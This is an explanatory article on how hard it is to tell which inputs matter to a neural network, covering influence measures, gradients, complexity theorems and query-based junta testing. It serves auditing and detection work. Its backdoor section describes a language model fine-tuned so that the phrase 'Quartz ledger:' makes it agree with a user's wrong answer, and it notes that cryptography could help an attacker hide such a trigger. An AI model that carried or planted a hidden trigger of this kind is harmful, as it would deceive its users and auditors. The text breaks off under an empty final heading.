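# How hard it is to tell which inputs matter to a neural network, from its weights or its behaviour

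## What it means for an input to matter, and why it might be hard to find out

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input may encode the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and the output a label such as "stop sign" or the next word of an answer. Engineers choose the network's general layout, called the architecture. A training procedure then adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called the weights, until the network gives the right outputs on example inputs. After training, the architecture and weights together determine what the network computes on every possible input.

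That function usually depends strongly on some inputs and hardly at all on others. People want to know which for different reasons. An engineer checking a medical classifier may want to know whether its verdict came from the scan or from a hospital's label in the corner of the image. An auditor may suspect that someone has built in a phrase that makes a model misbehave. People who want to steer a model need much the same information. Many people think networks are too big and too hard to interpret for any of them to get it. If that were right, the difficulty might even keep attackers out.

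### A network small enough to read

As an example, a network could have four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each either 0 or 1, and two internal units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2)
score = h₁ − 4h₂

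The answer is "yes" if the score is above zero. Twelve numbers, three of them zeros that the formulas leave out, determine everything this network does. A few inputs show how it behaves:

| x₁ x₂ x₃ x₄ | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| 0 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 0 0 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 1 1 1 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| 1 1 1 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | no |

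The answer simply follows x₁, with one exception: when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all on, the answer is "no" whatever x₁ is.

"Which inputs matter?" can mean three things. The first is which parts of a particular input drove its output. For the input 1100 it was x₁, since switching it off turns the "yes" into a "no", while switching off x₂ only lowers the score. Procedures that score the parts of a single input in this way are called attribution methods. The second is which input variables matter on average, over all the inputs the network might meet. That is x₁ again, by a wide margin. The third is whether some rare input changes the behaviour completely. The combination of x₂, x₃ and x₄ does, and answering the first two questions would not reveal it.

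### Influence, or what matters on average

Mathematicians have a standard measure for the average case, which grew out of the study of voting. In the textbook treatment by O'Donnell (2021), an input is *pivotal* when flipping it would change the outcome, and its influence is the probability that it is pivotal when all the inputs are random:

Inf_i(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)]

A dictator's vote has influence 1 and everyone else's has influence 0. In a majority vote among three people, each voter has influence 1/2. If the outcome is "yes" only when all n voters vote yes, each has influence 2^(1−n), which halves with each added voter. In the small network, x₁ has influence 7/8, because it decides the answer unless the other three are all on. Each of those three has influence 1/8, because it matters only when x₁ and the other two are on.

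If there are twenty switches instead of three, and all of them must be on before the answer flips, each switch has influence 2^(−20). A tester who flipped one of them on random inputs would need about a million tries, on average, to see the answer change. O'Donnell counts an input as *relevant* if its influence is above zero, so all twenty switches are relevant, even though influence, an average-case measure, is close to zero for each of them.

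A group of inputs can have far more influence than any of its members. Kahn, Kalai and Linial, in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, use a definition they credit to Ben-Or and Linial: a group's influence is the probability that it can still change the answer after every other input is set at random. The twenty switches together can change the answer whenever x₁ is on, which is half the time, so the group has an influence of one half, while each switch alone has an influence of one in a million. Kahn and colleagues also proved that any function that answers "yes" on half of its possible input settings has a group that can almost always change the answer, even though the group's share of the inputs shrinks towards zero as their number grows. The theorem guarantees that such a group exists, but an auditor still has to find it in a particular network.

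All these figures assume that inputs behave like fair coin flips, which real inputs don't. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026), a paper on constraint problems, defines influence relative to a chosen probability distribution. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out credit, is influence under one such distribution. The choice of distribution can greatly change an input's influence. If x₃ and x₄ in the four-input network were each on only once in a hundred inputs, the influence of x₂ would drop from 1/8 to 1/20,000 with the same weights.

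### The gradient, and who can compute it

Flipping an input works well when the input is yes/no. For a number such as a pixel's brightness, it is natural to measure how fast the output changes as that number changes. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for each input number.

Computing the gradient takes a forward pass and a backward pass. On the input 1100, the forward pass gives h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0. The backward pass starts from the score, which rises as fast as h₁. The neuron h₁ rises three times as fast as x₁ and as fast as x₂. The neuron h₂ is below its threshold, where ReLU outputs a constant zero, so small changes to its inputs have no effect. The gradient is therefore (3, 1, 0, 0).

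One backward run gives all four numbers, and it would give four million in the same way. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that this takes less than six times as much computation as running the function once, and typically two to three times as much, however many inputs there are. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the "cheap gradient principle". In a timing test in the 2015 survey, on a thermodynamics formula with 50 inputs, the backward method took about twice as long as evaluating the formula, while nudging the inputs one at a time took nearly 29 times as long as evaluating it. The main drawback is memory use, since the computer has to store or recompute the intermediate values. A large number of inputs is therefore no obstacle to computing at least this kind of sensitivity.

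The gradient is exact, but it only describes how the score changes very close to one input. At 1100, the gradient is zero for x₃ and x₄, yet turning both on changes the score from 3 to −1. At 1111, the gradient is (3, −3, −4, −4), which clearly shows the effect of the switches x₃ and x₄, but it is hard to find 1111 in the first place.

The backward run also needs the weights. White-box access means having the architecture and all the weights, while black-box access means only being able to give the network inputs and see its outputs. (The US standards agency, NIST (2025), also requires a white-box attacker to know the training data, and calls an attacker with the weights but not the data "gray-box".) A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Someone with white-box access can compute the sensitivity to all of them with about as much computation as a few runs take.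 Someone with black-box access who changes them one at a time needs 150,528 extra runs, and may see only a label after each.

### Backdoors and triggers

The twenty-switch network is a miniature of a real model with a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example in which a small open language model, the base model, is trained further to produce a fine-tune. Most of the new training examples teach the model to answer that the capital of Peru is Lima even when the user suggests Quito. In the rest, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the target answer agrees with the user's wrong suggestion. The fine-tune then answers "Lima" to the plain question and "Quito" to the same question with the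 phrase in front.

Ordinary testing shows nothing wrong. A working backdoor in Khilar's models responds to nearly every triggered prompt, while accuracy on normal questions stays at about 88 per cent, where it was before. The attacker needs a trigger that is rare in normal use, as NIST points out, because otherwise the misbehaviour would show up in everyday use and make people suspicious. Not every backdoor is malicious. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines the language model Gaperon-8B, whose makers planted a nine-token Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

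Detecting that a model has a backdoor is easier than trigger recovery, which means working out the phrase that activates it. Anyone who recovers the phrase can confirm the backdoor by trying it, but a backdoor can be detected without finding the phrase. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows nearly six billion billion four-token strings, so guessing is hopeless. But an auditor doesn't have to guess. With white-box access to a fine-tuned model and a trusted copy of the base model, they can subtract one set of weights from the other and see exactly what the extra training changed.

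### Three proposed causes of the difficulty

Explanations of why this is hard tend to come in three versions, and *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a survey from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, contains some form of each. The simplest is size. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel cite models with many millions of weights, and input spaces so large that training never covers most of them. Their smallest example, a network called LeNet-5 that reads handwritten digits, has about 60,000 weights and 2^6272 possible inputs. But a network with few weights can still have many possible inputs. The twenty-switch network has only 46 weights, including constants. A tester limited to random inputs would need around a million tries to notice a switch, while someone reading the weights would see twenty identical numbers in a row.

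Another explanation is that the weights are unreadable. Berghoff and colleagues argue that no human can translate a deep network's internal representation into terms that explain how it works. They conclude that attacks can essentially be detected only from incorrect behaviour, not by inspecting the model. The premise still largely holds. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, finds that the work remains limited to toy models or small fragments of larger ones. But the premise doesn't establish the conclusion, because computing a gradient extracts useful information from weights that nobody understands, and other procedures might do the same for triggers.

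What matters in an input may also be a feature, a property that the network has learned to represent internally. Berghoff and colleagues describe a poisoned traffic-sign classifier that mistakes a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed limit of 100. The mistake depends on the property "yellow note on a stop sign" more than on any individual pixel. If nobody knows which properties the network represents, an investigator could learn very little from even a perfectly accurate list of influential pixels. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, would make those properties harder to identify. *Unboxing the Black Box* adds that researchers have trouble telling an explanation that reflects the model's real computation from one that people have imposed on it.

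All three describe large networks, but whether they make influential inputs hard to find is a separate claim that can be tested. If size is the obstacle, triggers in small networks ought to be easy to recover. If unreadable weights are the obstacle, an auditor who has the weights should do little better than one who can only query the network. If the features are the obstacle, the search should get easier once someone has worked out what they are. The cause may also be something else, and some of these questions may be hard for any network, even a small and tidy one, because the pattern that matters is one among astronomically many.

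### Opacity is not secrecy

Opacity, the difficulty of understanding a network, is separate from secrecy, which depends on who has the weights. Anyone can download SmolLM2-360M, one of the open models in Khilar's experiments, but its weights are a few hundred million unlabelled numbers. A lender might keep a credit-scoring formula secret even though it has only five weights and a schoolchild could follow it. The companies that guard their weights most closely also find their own networks hard to understand. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every frontier lab now has a team whose job is to figure out what its own AI is doing. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted by Computer Weekly, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

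In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Relying on a hidden design instead is called security through obscurity, and the usual case against it is practical. Many people know a design, so it tends to leak, and replacing it is slower and more expensive than changing a key. Hiding a design also hides its flaws from people who would have fixed them. Parts of the encryption in GSM mobile phones and TETRA radios relied on obscurity, and researchers eventually broke them. Most engineers concede that obscurity, when added to sound protection, makes an attacker spend more time and money, which is sometimes enough to send the attacker elsewhere.

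Berghoff and colleagues saw the same pattern in defences against inputs crafted to fool a network. These defences might work against an attacker who did not know how they operated, but an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs attacks against it, could get past them. In 2020, Berghoff and colleagues knew of no general defence that reliably withstood adaptive attackers.

It is not obvious what counts as the key in a neural network, but a backdoor's trigger fits much better than the weights do. The trigger is short and arbitrary, and its owner can pick a new one for the next model. The weights are enormous and expensive to replace, and every answer the network gives depends on them. Whether a trigger can stay hidden from someone who has all the weights can be stated as a precise mathematical question.

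Kerckhoffs's rule fits opacity less neatly, because it concerns facts that the owner knows and the enemy might learn, while an opaque network contains facts that nobody, including its owner, has worked out. An attacker can succeed without these facts by finding a single input that works, but an auditor who wants to rule out a backdoor has to know something about all the inputs nobody has tried. By this reasoning, opacity would hurt the defender more than the attacker, though how much more depends on what each can compute from the weights.

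## Theorems on finding influential inputs from the weights

Anyone with a network's weights can run it on any input and quickly compute the gradient there, but it is much harder to decide whether a particular input variable could ever change the output. No fast method can do this for every network unless a large family of famously hard problems also has fast solutions. The proof is short and works by building a network from a logical formula.

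### Logic from ReLU neurons

When inputs are 0 or 1, one or two ReLU neurons can compute each basic operation of logic:

NOT a = ReLU(1 − a)
a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)
a OR b = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − a − b))

The AND neuron gives 1 only when both inputs are on, because otherwise a + b − 1 is zero or less. In the OR formula, the inner neuron detects the case where both inputs are off, and the outer one reverses it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses gates of this kind to turn any logical circuit into an equivalent network. The conversion takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, which computer scientists generally count as fast. So if a question about logical formulas is hard, the corresponding question about networks is hard too.

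The standard hard problem is satisfiability, which is deciding whether any setting of the variables in a formula φ(x) makes it true. We can turn this into a question about influence by adding an input, y, and building a network that computes "φ(x) and y". If no setting of x makes φ true, the output is always 0 and y never matters. If some setting does, the output at that setting equals y. So y matters somewhere exactly when φ is satisfiable, and a fast test for whether an input ever matters would also be a fast test for satisfiability.

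### A case with three variables

Suppose φ consists of three rules: x₁ or x₂ must be on; if x₁ is on, x₃ must be on; and x₂ and x₃ must not both be on. One neuron per rule can detect a violation, and an output neuron combines them with y:

b₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
b₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₃)
b₃ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1)
output = ReLU(y − b₁ − b₂ − b₃)

Any broken rule cancels y. With three variables, it is easy to check every case:

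| x₁ x₂ x₃ | Neuron that fires | Output if y = 0 | Output if y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | b₁ | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | b₁ | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | b₃ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | b₂ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | b₂ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | b₃ | 0 | 0 |

The input y matters in two of the eight rows, so its influence is 1/4. A fourth rule, "if x₂ then x₁", would rule out 010 and lower the influence to 1/8. A fifth, "if x₁ then x₂", would rule out 101, so y would never matter, even though it would still feed into the output neuron with a weight of 1. The gradient wouldn't show this change. At 000 with y off, for example, the gradient with respect to y is zero whether or not a solution exists elsewhere.

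With 300 variables, the table would have 2^300 rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. There are faster methods than writing out the table, and one of them is always fast if each rule involves only two variables. But with three variables per rule, the problem is as hard as it is with rules of any size.

Each hidden neuron in this network stands for a rule that fits in a few words, and an auditor could read all the rules off the weights. Reading the weights was enough to expose the trigger in the twenty-switch network, but here it gives the auditor a complete and accurate description of the network and still leaves the puzzle defined by the rules to solve. So unreadable weights and unknown features can't be the only causes of difficulty.

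### Proving that an input matters, and proving that it doesn't

Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. For satisfiability, the proof is a setting of x that obeys all the rules. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists (that P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. The hardness results here all depend on that assumption or a related one.

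The class coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a quickly checkable proof. "Is y irrelevant?" is a coNP question because a single setting where y matters proves that the answer is "no". Nobody knows of a short proof that would always confirm a "yes". This formalizes the attacker's advantage over the auditor.

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved results of this kind for multilayer ReLU networks. They call an input globally redundant if it never matters (influence 0) and globally necessary if flipping it always changes the answer (influence 1). Both properties are coNP-complete to decide. In the network for "φ(x) and y", for example, y is globally redundant if φ is never true and globally necessary if φ is always true.

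Between those extremes, the influence of y is the number of solutions of φ divided by 2^n, where n is the number of variables in x. Computing it exactly means counting solutions, and the class #P consists of such counting problems. A count also shows whether any solution exists, so counting is at least as hard as satisfiability, and theorists believe that the hardest problems in #P are much harder. Random sampling gives a rough estimate of the influence with little computation, but it tends to miss rare triggers.

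Bassan and colleagues also found that every function that isn't constant has exactly one minimal set of inputs whose values always determine its answer, and that this set contains exactly the inputs that ever matter. An investigator can therefore test the inputs one at a time, in any order, with a verification tool, a program that tries to prove that a network has some property whatever values its inputs take. Each test may be slow, but only one is needed per input. The resulting list may not be very informative, though, because in the twenty-switch network it would contain every input.

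### Explaining a single answer

Barceló and colleagues studied questions about a network's answer to one particular input. The four-input network from the previous section can illustrate them. It answered "yes" to 1100, and its answer matched x₁ unless x₂, x₃ and x₄ were all on.

One question is how few inputs would have to change to flip the answer. For 1100, switching off x₁ is enough. Another is whether fixing some of the inputs guarantees the answer whatever values the rest take. A set of inputs that does this is called a sufficient reason. Holding x₁ on isn't sufficient, because the other three could all come on, but holding x₁ on and x₄ off is. A natural follow-up is to find the smallest sufficient reason. Here it has two members and isn't unique, since holding x₁ on and x₃ off works equally well. The last question is what share of the possible settings of the remaining inputs keeps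 the answer. With only x₁ held on, seven of the eight do.

Barceló and colleagues compared multilayer networks with perceptrons, which have a single layer: multiply each input by a weight, add everything up, and answer "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. Together with the results of Bassan and colleagues on redundancy and necessity, their findings look like this:

| Question | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
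|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs flip this answer? | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee this answer? | fast | coNP-complete |
| Do any k inputs guarantee this answer? | fast | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| How many completions give "yes"? | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Does flipping this input always change the answer? | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is this input irrelevant everywhere? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

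Perceptrons are easy in the top three rows because each input affects the score independently of the others. For example, with weights of 3, −5 and −2 and a threshold of zero, the input 101 scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the answer is "yes". Flipping the first input lowers the score by 3, flipping the second lowers it by 5, and flipping the third raises it by 2. To find out whether k flips can change the answer, one only has to try the k flips that lower the score most. The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason, by fixing inputs in that order until the remaining ones can't change the answer.

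In a multilayer network, the effect of one change can depend on all the others. Barceló and colleagues relate the smallest-change problem to vertex cover, which asks whether at most k junctions on a road map can be chosen so that every road has a chosen junction at one end or both. They build a network with one input per junction that answers "yes" when the junctions switched on cover every road. Starting from all inputs off, the minimum number of changes that produces a "yes" is the size of the smallest set of junctions that covers every road. The smallest-change problem is therefore at least as hard as vertex cover, which is NP-complete.

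Finding the smallest sufficient reason is even harder. The problem belongs to the class Σ₂ᴾ, which contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible response?" Here the choice is which inputs to hold fixed, and the responses are all the values the other inputs could take. Even with a tool that instantly answered any NP question, solving the problem would, under standard assumptions, take exponentially many calls to the tool in the worst case.

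These proofs need only a few layers, so the problems are already hard for shallow networks. Depth may add some difficulty. Using a finer analysis that treats the number of allowed changes as small, Barceló and colleagues showed that the smallest-change problem is strictly harder with 36 layers than with 6, under an additional assumption and for networks whose weights have limited precision.

Researchers who try to reverse-engineer networks face a similar problem when they look for a circuit, a small subset of the neurons and connections that accounts for some behaviour. In the network for "φ(x) and y", replacing the output neuron with a constant zero leaves every answer unchanged exactly when φ has no solution. So even checking that one neuron is dispensable can be as hard as satisfiability. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*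 (2025), studied many versions of the search for circuits in multilayer networks and found many intractable, though some more modest ones are feasible.

### Settling for an approximate answer

An engineer might accept a few inputs that preserve the answer 95 per cent of the time when the others are random, rather than under every possible completion. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies this version for Boolean circuits, which it treats as special cases of neural networks. It calls a set of inputs δ-relevant if holding the set fixed preserves the answer with probability at least δ. In the four-input network, x₁ alone is 0.85-relevant for the input 1100, since it preserves the answer in 87.5 per cent of completions.

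Deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k inputs exists is complete for the class NP^PP. PP covers questions about whether most random settings give "yes", and NP^PP covers questions that require finding a candidate that passes such a majority test. This problem is, if anything, harder than the one with strict guarantees.

Part of the difficulty comes from borderline cases, such as telling a probability of 95 per cent from 94.9999 per cent. Nobody needs that much precision, so Wäldchen and colleagues relaxed the problem by letting a method answer either way when the true probability falls in a gap just below δ. Sampling is then enough to check any one candidate set, but they proved that finding a small set that qualifies is still hard. With d inputs, a method that simply returns all of them gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest one that qualifies. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time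 method can guarantee to do much better on every function, because none can guarantee a factor of d to any fixed power below 1, such as d^0.99.

The proof again starts with a formula, from which Wäldchen and colleagues build a function that outputs "yes" if the formula is true or if a long list of extra inputs are all on. They then ask for an explanation of the output when every input is on. Each variable of the formula is an AND of several inputs, so it is almost always off when those inputs are random, and stays on when they are held on. If the formula has a solution, holding a fairly small set of inputs makes it true most of the time. If it has none, only the extra inputs can produce a "yes", and an explanation has to hold nearly all of them. Because the list can be made very long, even a poor approximation would be enough to tell the two cases apart, and so to solve satisfiability.

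### Is it the number of weights?

A network with twenty yes/no inputs has only about a million possible combinations of input values. With enough computing power, an auditor could run the network on all of them and answer every question in this section, even if it had a trillion weights. A perceptron with a million inputs has a million weights, and a laptop can quickly sort them to find the smallest change that flips an answer. A network that checks 1,000 three-variable rules over 300 variables needs only about 5,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the digit-recognition network LeNet-5. But every known method that is guaranteed to work on networks of this kind can take time that grows exponentially with their size.

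Some questions are hard even for linear models. Suppose a perceptron has four inputs with weights 3, 5, 9 and 14, plus an input y with weight 1, and outputs "yes" when the weights of the active inputs total at least 18. Then y matters, because 3 + 14 = 17 and turning y on changes the output. If the threshold is 21, y never matters, because no combination of the other weights adds up to exactly 20. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the subset-sum problem, which is why the problem in the last row of the table is hard for both kinds of model.

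Subset-sum is hard only when the weights are very long numbers. With a thousand inputs and whole-number weights from 0 to 255, there are at most 255,001 possible totals, and a computer can quickly list the ones that occur. Barceló and colleagues show that counting completions also becomes fast for perceptrons with small whole-number weights, and that the count can always be approximated well for perceptrons. Under the usual assumptions, neither result holds for multilayer networks.

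Interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the values of others, is a better candidate than size. Neural additive models make it possible to test this, because they pass each input through its own small network and add up the results. Each curve can be as complicated as its small network allows, but the inputs never interact. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that finds the smallest sufficient reason in such a model. It ranks the inputs by how far each could pull the score towards the opposite answer if it varied within a set range, then searches for the number of top-ranked inputs that must be held fixed. After the ranking, the number of verification queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so a thousand inputs would need around ten.

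Even limited interaction between inputs makes the problem hard again. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) considered additive models in which each term may depend on a few inputs together. They proved that for some fixed maximum number of inputs per term, finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, as it is for unrestricted networks. The theorem doesn't give that number, so it leaves open whether pairs are enough to make the problem hard. The simpler question of whether an input ever matters is hard with three inputs per term, because the rule-checking network's score is y minus a sum of terms that each depend on at most three inputs.

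The smallest sufficient reason is also easier to find if the inputs fall into small groups, with inputs interacting only within their own group. Refaeli and colleagues can then find it with a number of solver calls that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. They tested this on nine tabular datasets, using models with pairwise interactions. On German Credit, a loan-risk dataset, the sufficient reasons they found contained 31 per cent of the inputs on average and took 216 seconds to find. A standard method that discards inputs one at a time kept 66 per cent and took 3,064 seconds. These were small models designed to have sparse interactions, and language models are not designed that way.

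### What worst cases leave open

All these theorems concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast and correct on every network, but nobody would train most of the networks they cover. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their result doesn't make the task impossible in practice, since people regularly solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. Satisfiability solvers, for example, often handle engineering formulas with many thousands of variables. Trained networks might be similarly manageable, but verification tools can't yet show whether the largest ones are. Refaeli and colleagues acknowledge that existing tools don't scale to state-of-the-art networks.

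The theorems also cover every combination of input values, including images that look like static and text that nobody would write. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, show that considering only realistic inputs can make an auditor's problem harder. Someone has to specify which inputs are realistic, usually by training a second model to recognise them, and any explanation then depends on both models. Even for a decision tree, where a minimal sufficient reason is normally quick to find, the task can become NP-hard when a neural network is used to identify the realistic inputs.

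The theorems also do not show how an attacker could hide a trigger. The attacker has to produce a network that is hard for others to analyse while knowing the input that activates it. A problem can be hard in the worst case even if almost every example that anyone knows how to generate is easy. The attacker needs problems that are reliably hard and come with a known solution, which cryptography provides.

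## Theorems on finding influential inputs from behaviour

Someone with black-box access can't compute a gradient or read rules off the weights, so the natural measure of difficulty is how many times they have to run the network. Some limits on this number hold without unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP. A modest number of runs, which doesn't depend on the size of the network, is enough to find effects that show up often.

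### Measuring a large influence

To estimate the influence of one yes/no input, pick a random setting of all the inputs, run the network, flip the input in question and run the network again. The share of such pairs in which the answer changes is an estimate of the influence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of random samples strays from its true value, gives for m pairs:

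Pr[the estimate is off by more than t] ≤ 2e^(−2mt²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, t is 0.01 and the right-hand side is 0.05, so m = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 pairs. The formula doesn't include the number of weights or inputs, so 18,400 pairs are enough for both the four-input network and a model with a trillion weights, although each run of the larger model takes far more computation.

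Extra precision requires more pairs than extra confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent takes about 38,000 pairs, while cutting the error to 0.001 takes 1.8 million. If the true influence is one in a million, the estimate after 18,400 pairs will very probably be zero, which is accurate to within 0.01 but does not help someone looking for a trigger.

### Binary search

Measuring a million input variables one at a time in this way would take 18 billion pairs. If only a few of them matter, there is a much quicker method, which Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, credits to Blum, Hellerstein and Littlestone. The investigator starts with two inputs that get different answers, then builds a hybrid that copies the first input in half of the places where the two differ and the second in the other half. The hybrid's answer must differ from that of one of the originals, and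 those two form a new pair with half as many differences. Repeating this until one difference is left identifies a variable that matters. A million differences take about 20 runs, since 2^20 is just over a million.

The four-input network outputs "yes" on 1100 and "no" on 1111. It also outputs "yes" on the hybrid 1110, which differs from 1111 only in x₄, so x₄ matters. The gradient at 1100 did not show this. A single run on 1110 did, but only because 1111 was already available for comparison.

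A function that depends on at most k of its n input variables is called a k-junta. *Learning Juntas* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2003) describes how to find all the relevant variables when the learner can choose which inputs to test, and credits the observation to Blum and Langley. The method tries random inputs until two give different outputs, finds one relevant variable by binary search between those two inputs, then repeats the search with that variable held on and then held off. Unless its output is constant, a k-junta gives its less common output on at least a 1/2^k fraction of inputs, so for small k two different outputs turn up quickly, however many irrelevant variables there are.

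For the twenty-switch network, this method finds x₁ almost immediately, but getting one "no" with x₁ held on still takes about a million random inputs. After that, turning the switches off one at a time identifies all of them in twenty more runs. Nearly all the runs go into finding the first triggered input. The same is true of text, where someone who finds a triggered 200-token prompt in a log can replace the tokens one by one and see which replacements stop the misbehaviour.

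Blais studied the related problem of testing whether a function is close to some k-junta. The method first sorts the inputs into random groups. In each round, it draws random values for all the inputs, then redraws the values in every group not yet set aside. If the function's output changes, binary search finds a group that contains a relevant input, and the method sets that group aside. The function fails the test if the method sets aside more than k groups. With k = 10 and a tolerance of 1 per cent, this takes at most 26,400 runs for the comparisons and fewer than 1,500 for the binary searches, whether there are a thousand inputs or a billion. The inputs can be tokens instead of yes/no values, as long as they are independent of each other.

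The test needs few queries because of the tolerance. The twenty-switch network differs from x₁ on only about one input in two million, so it would pass as a function of one variable about 99.8 per cent of the time. A test like this can show that a network mostly depends on a few inputs, but it can't rule out a backdoor.

Choosing each input based on earlier answers can also reduce the number of runs needed. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) reviews the known bounds for testing juntas, which are functions that depend on at most k of their input variables. If the inputs follow an unknown distribution, the best adaptive method needs a number of runs that grows only slightly faster than k, while any method that fixes all its runs in advance needs a number that grows exponentially with k.

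### Watching instead of choosing

An investigator who has only a log of other people's prompts and the model's answers can't choose inputs. Parity is the clearest example of how much this matters. Suppose a network has a thousand inputs and computes the parity of ten of them, answering "yes" when an odd number of the ten are on. Each of the ten has an influence of 1, the highest possible. Someone who can choose inputs can find the ten in 1,001 runs by running the network on any setting of the inputs, then flipping each input in turn.

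In a log of random inputs, though, none of the ten correlates with the answer, because the other nine are equally likely to make the total odd or even. Knowing nine of them doesn't help predict the answer either. Only all ten together predict it, and there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of ten.

Linear algebra avoids searching through them. Let cᵢ be 1 if input i belongs to the hidden set and 0 if it doesn't, and use arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Each logged example then becomes an equation. With four inputs, a log might give:

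| Input | Answer | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1110 | even | c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0 |
| 0110 | odd | c₂ + c₃ = 1 |
| 0011 | odd | c₃ + c₄ = 1 |
| 0111 | odd | c₂ + c₃ + c₄ = 1 |

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives c₁ = 1, and subtracting the third from the fourth gives c₂ = 0. Then c₃ = 1 and c₄ = 0, so the hidden set is x₁ and x₃. A computer can solve a thousand such equations quickly.

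If one answer in ten is wrong at random, this method fails, because the errors spread through the subtractions and nobody knows which equations to leave out. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, reports that the best known method for noisy parity takes time that grows almost exponentially with the number of inputs, and that researchers commonly believe no polynomial-time method exists. The noisy problem becomes easy if we can choose the inputs. Flipping one of the ten relevant inputs changes the recorded answer 82 per cent of the time, while flipping an irrelevant one changes it 18 per cent of the time. For each of the thousand inputs, about 50 random pairs of examples that differ only in that input are enough to separate all the relevant inputs from the irrelevant ones with 95 per cent confidence.

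Many ordinary analyses of a log use only averages, such as how often a certain word goes with a certain answer. Theorists study this kind of analysis in the statistical query model, where the investigator asks for the average of some property of the examples and gets a reply accurate to within a tolerance τ. Mossel and colleagues point out that finding a parity of k inputs this way takes at least τ² times as many queries as there are possible sets of k inputs. For ten inputs out of a thousand and a tolerance of 0.01, that is at least 2.6 × 10^19 queries. The proof of this limit relies on no unproved assumptions, and the limit applies even without noise. Linear algebra is not subject to it because it uses individual examples instead of averages.

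For juntas in general, trying every set of k inputs takes about n^k steps. Mossel and colleagues reduced this to about n^(0.704k) for uniformly random examples. They proved that every k-junta either correlates with some group of fewer than about 0.7k inputs, which a search can find, or has a formula simple enough to find with linear algebra. Servedio reports that Gregory Valiant holds the current record, about n^(0.6k). For ten inputs out of a thousand, ignoring smaller factors, the three methods take about 10^30, 10^21 and 10^18 steps. If the learner can choose the inputs, the time is polynomial in n and 2^k.

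Most juntas aren't this difficult. Mossel and colleagues show that in almost every k-junta picked at random, each relevant input correlates with the answer. The same is true of every monotone junta, where turning an input on can never turn a "yes" into a "no", and of every junta, parity included, for almost any choice of how often each input is on. Real inputs are rarely perfect coin flips, but the correlations can still be tiny. If each input in the ten-input parity is on 60 per cent of the time, the answer's correlation with each relevant input is about 0.0000005, and detecting it would take trillions of examples.

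Influential inputs are easier to find in some logs than in random ones. *MCMC Learning* (2013) considers logs in which the examples change a little at a time, as when a user keeps editing the same prompt. These logs help because the investigator can note which changes altered the answer.

### Counting triggers

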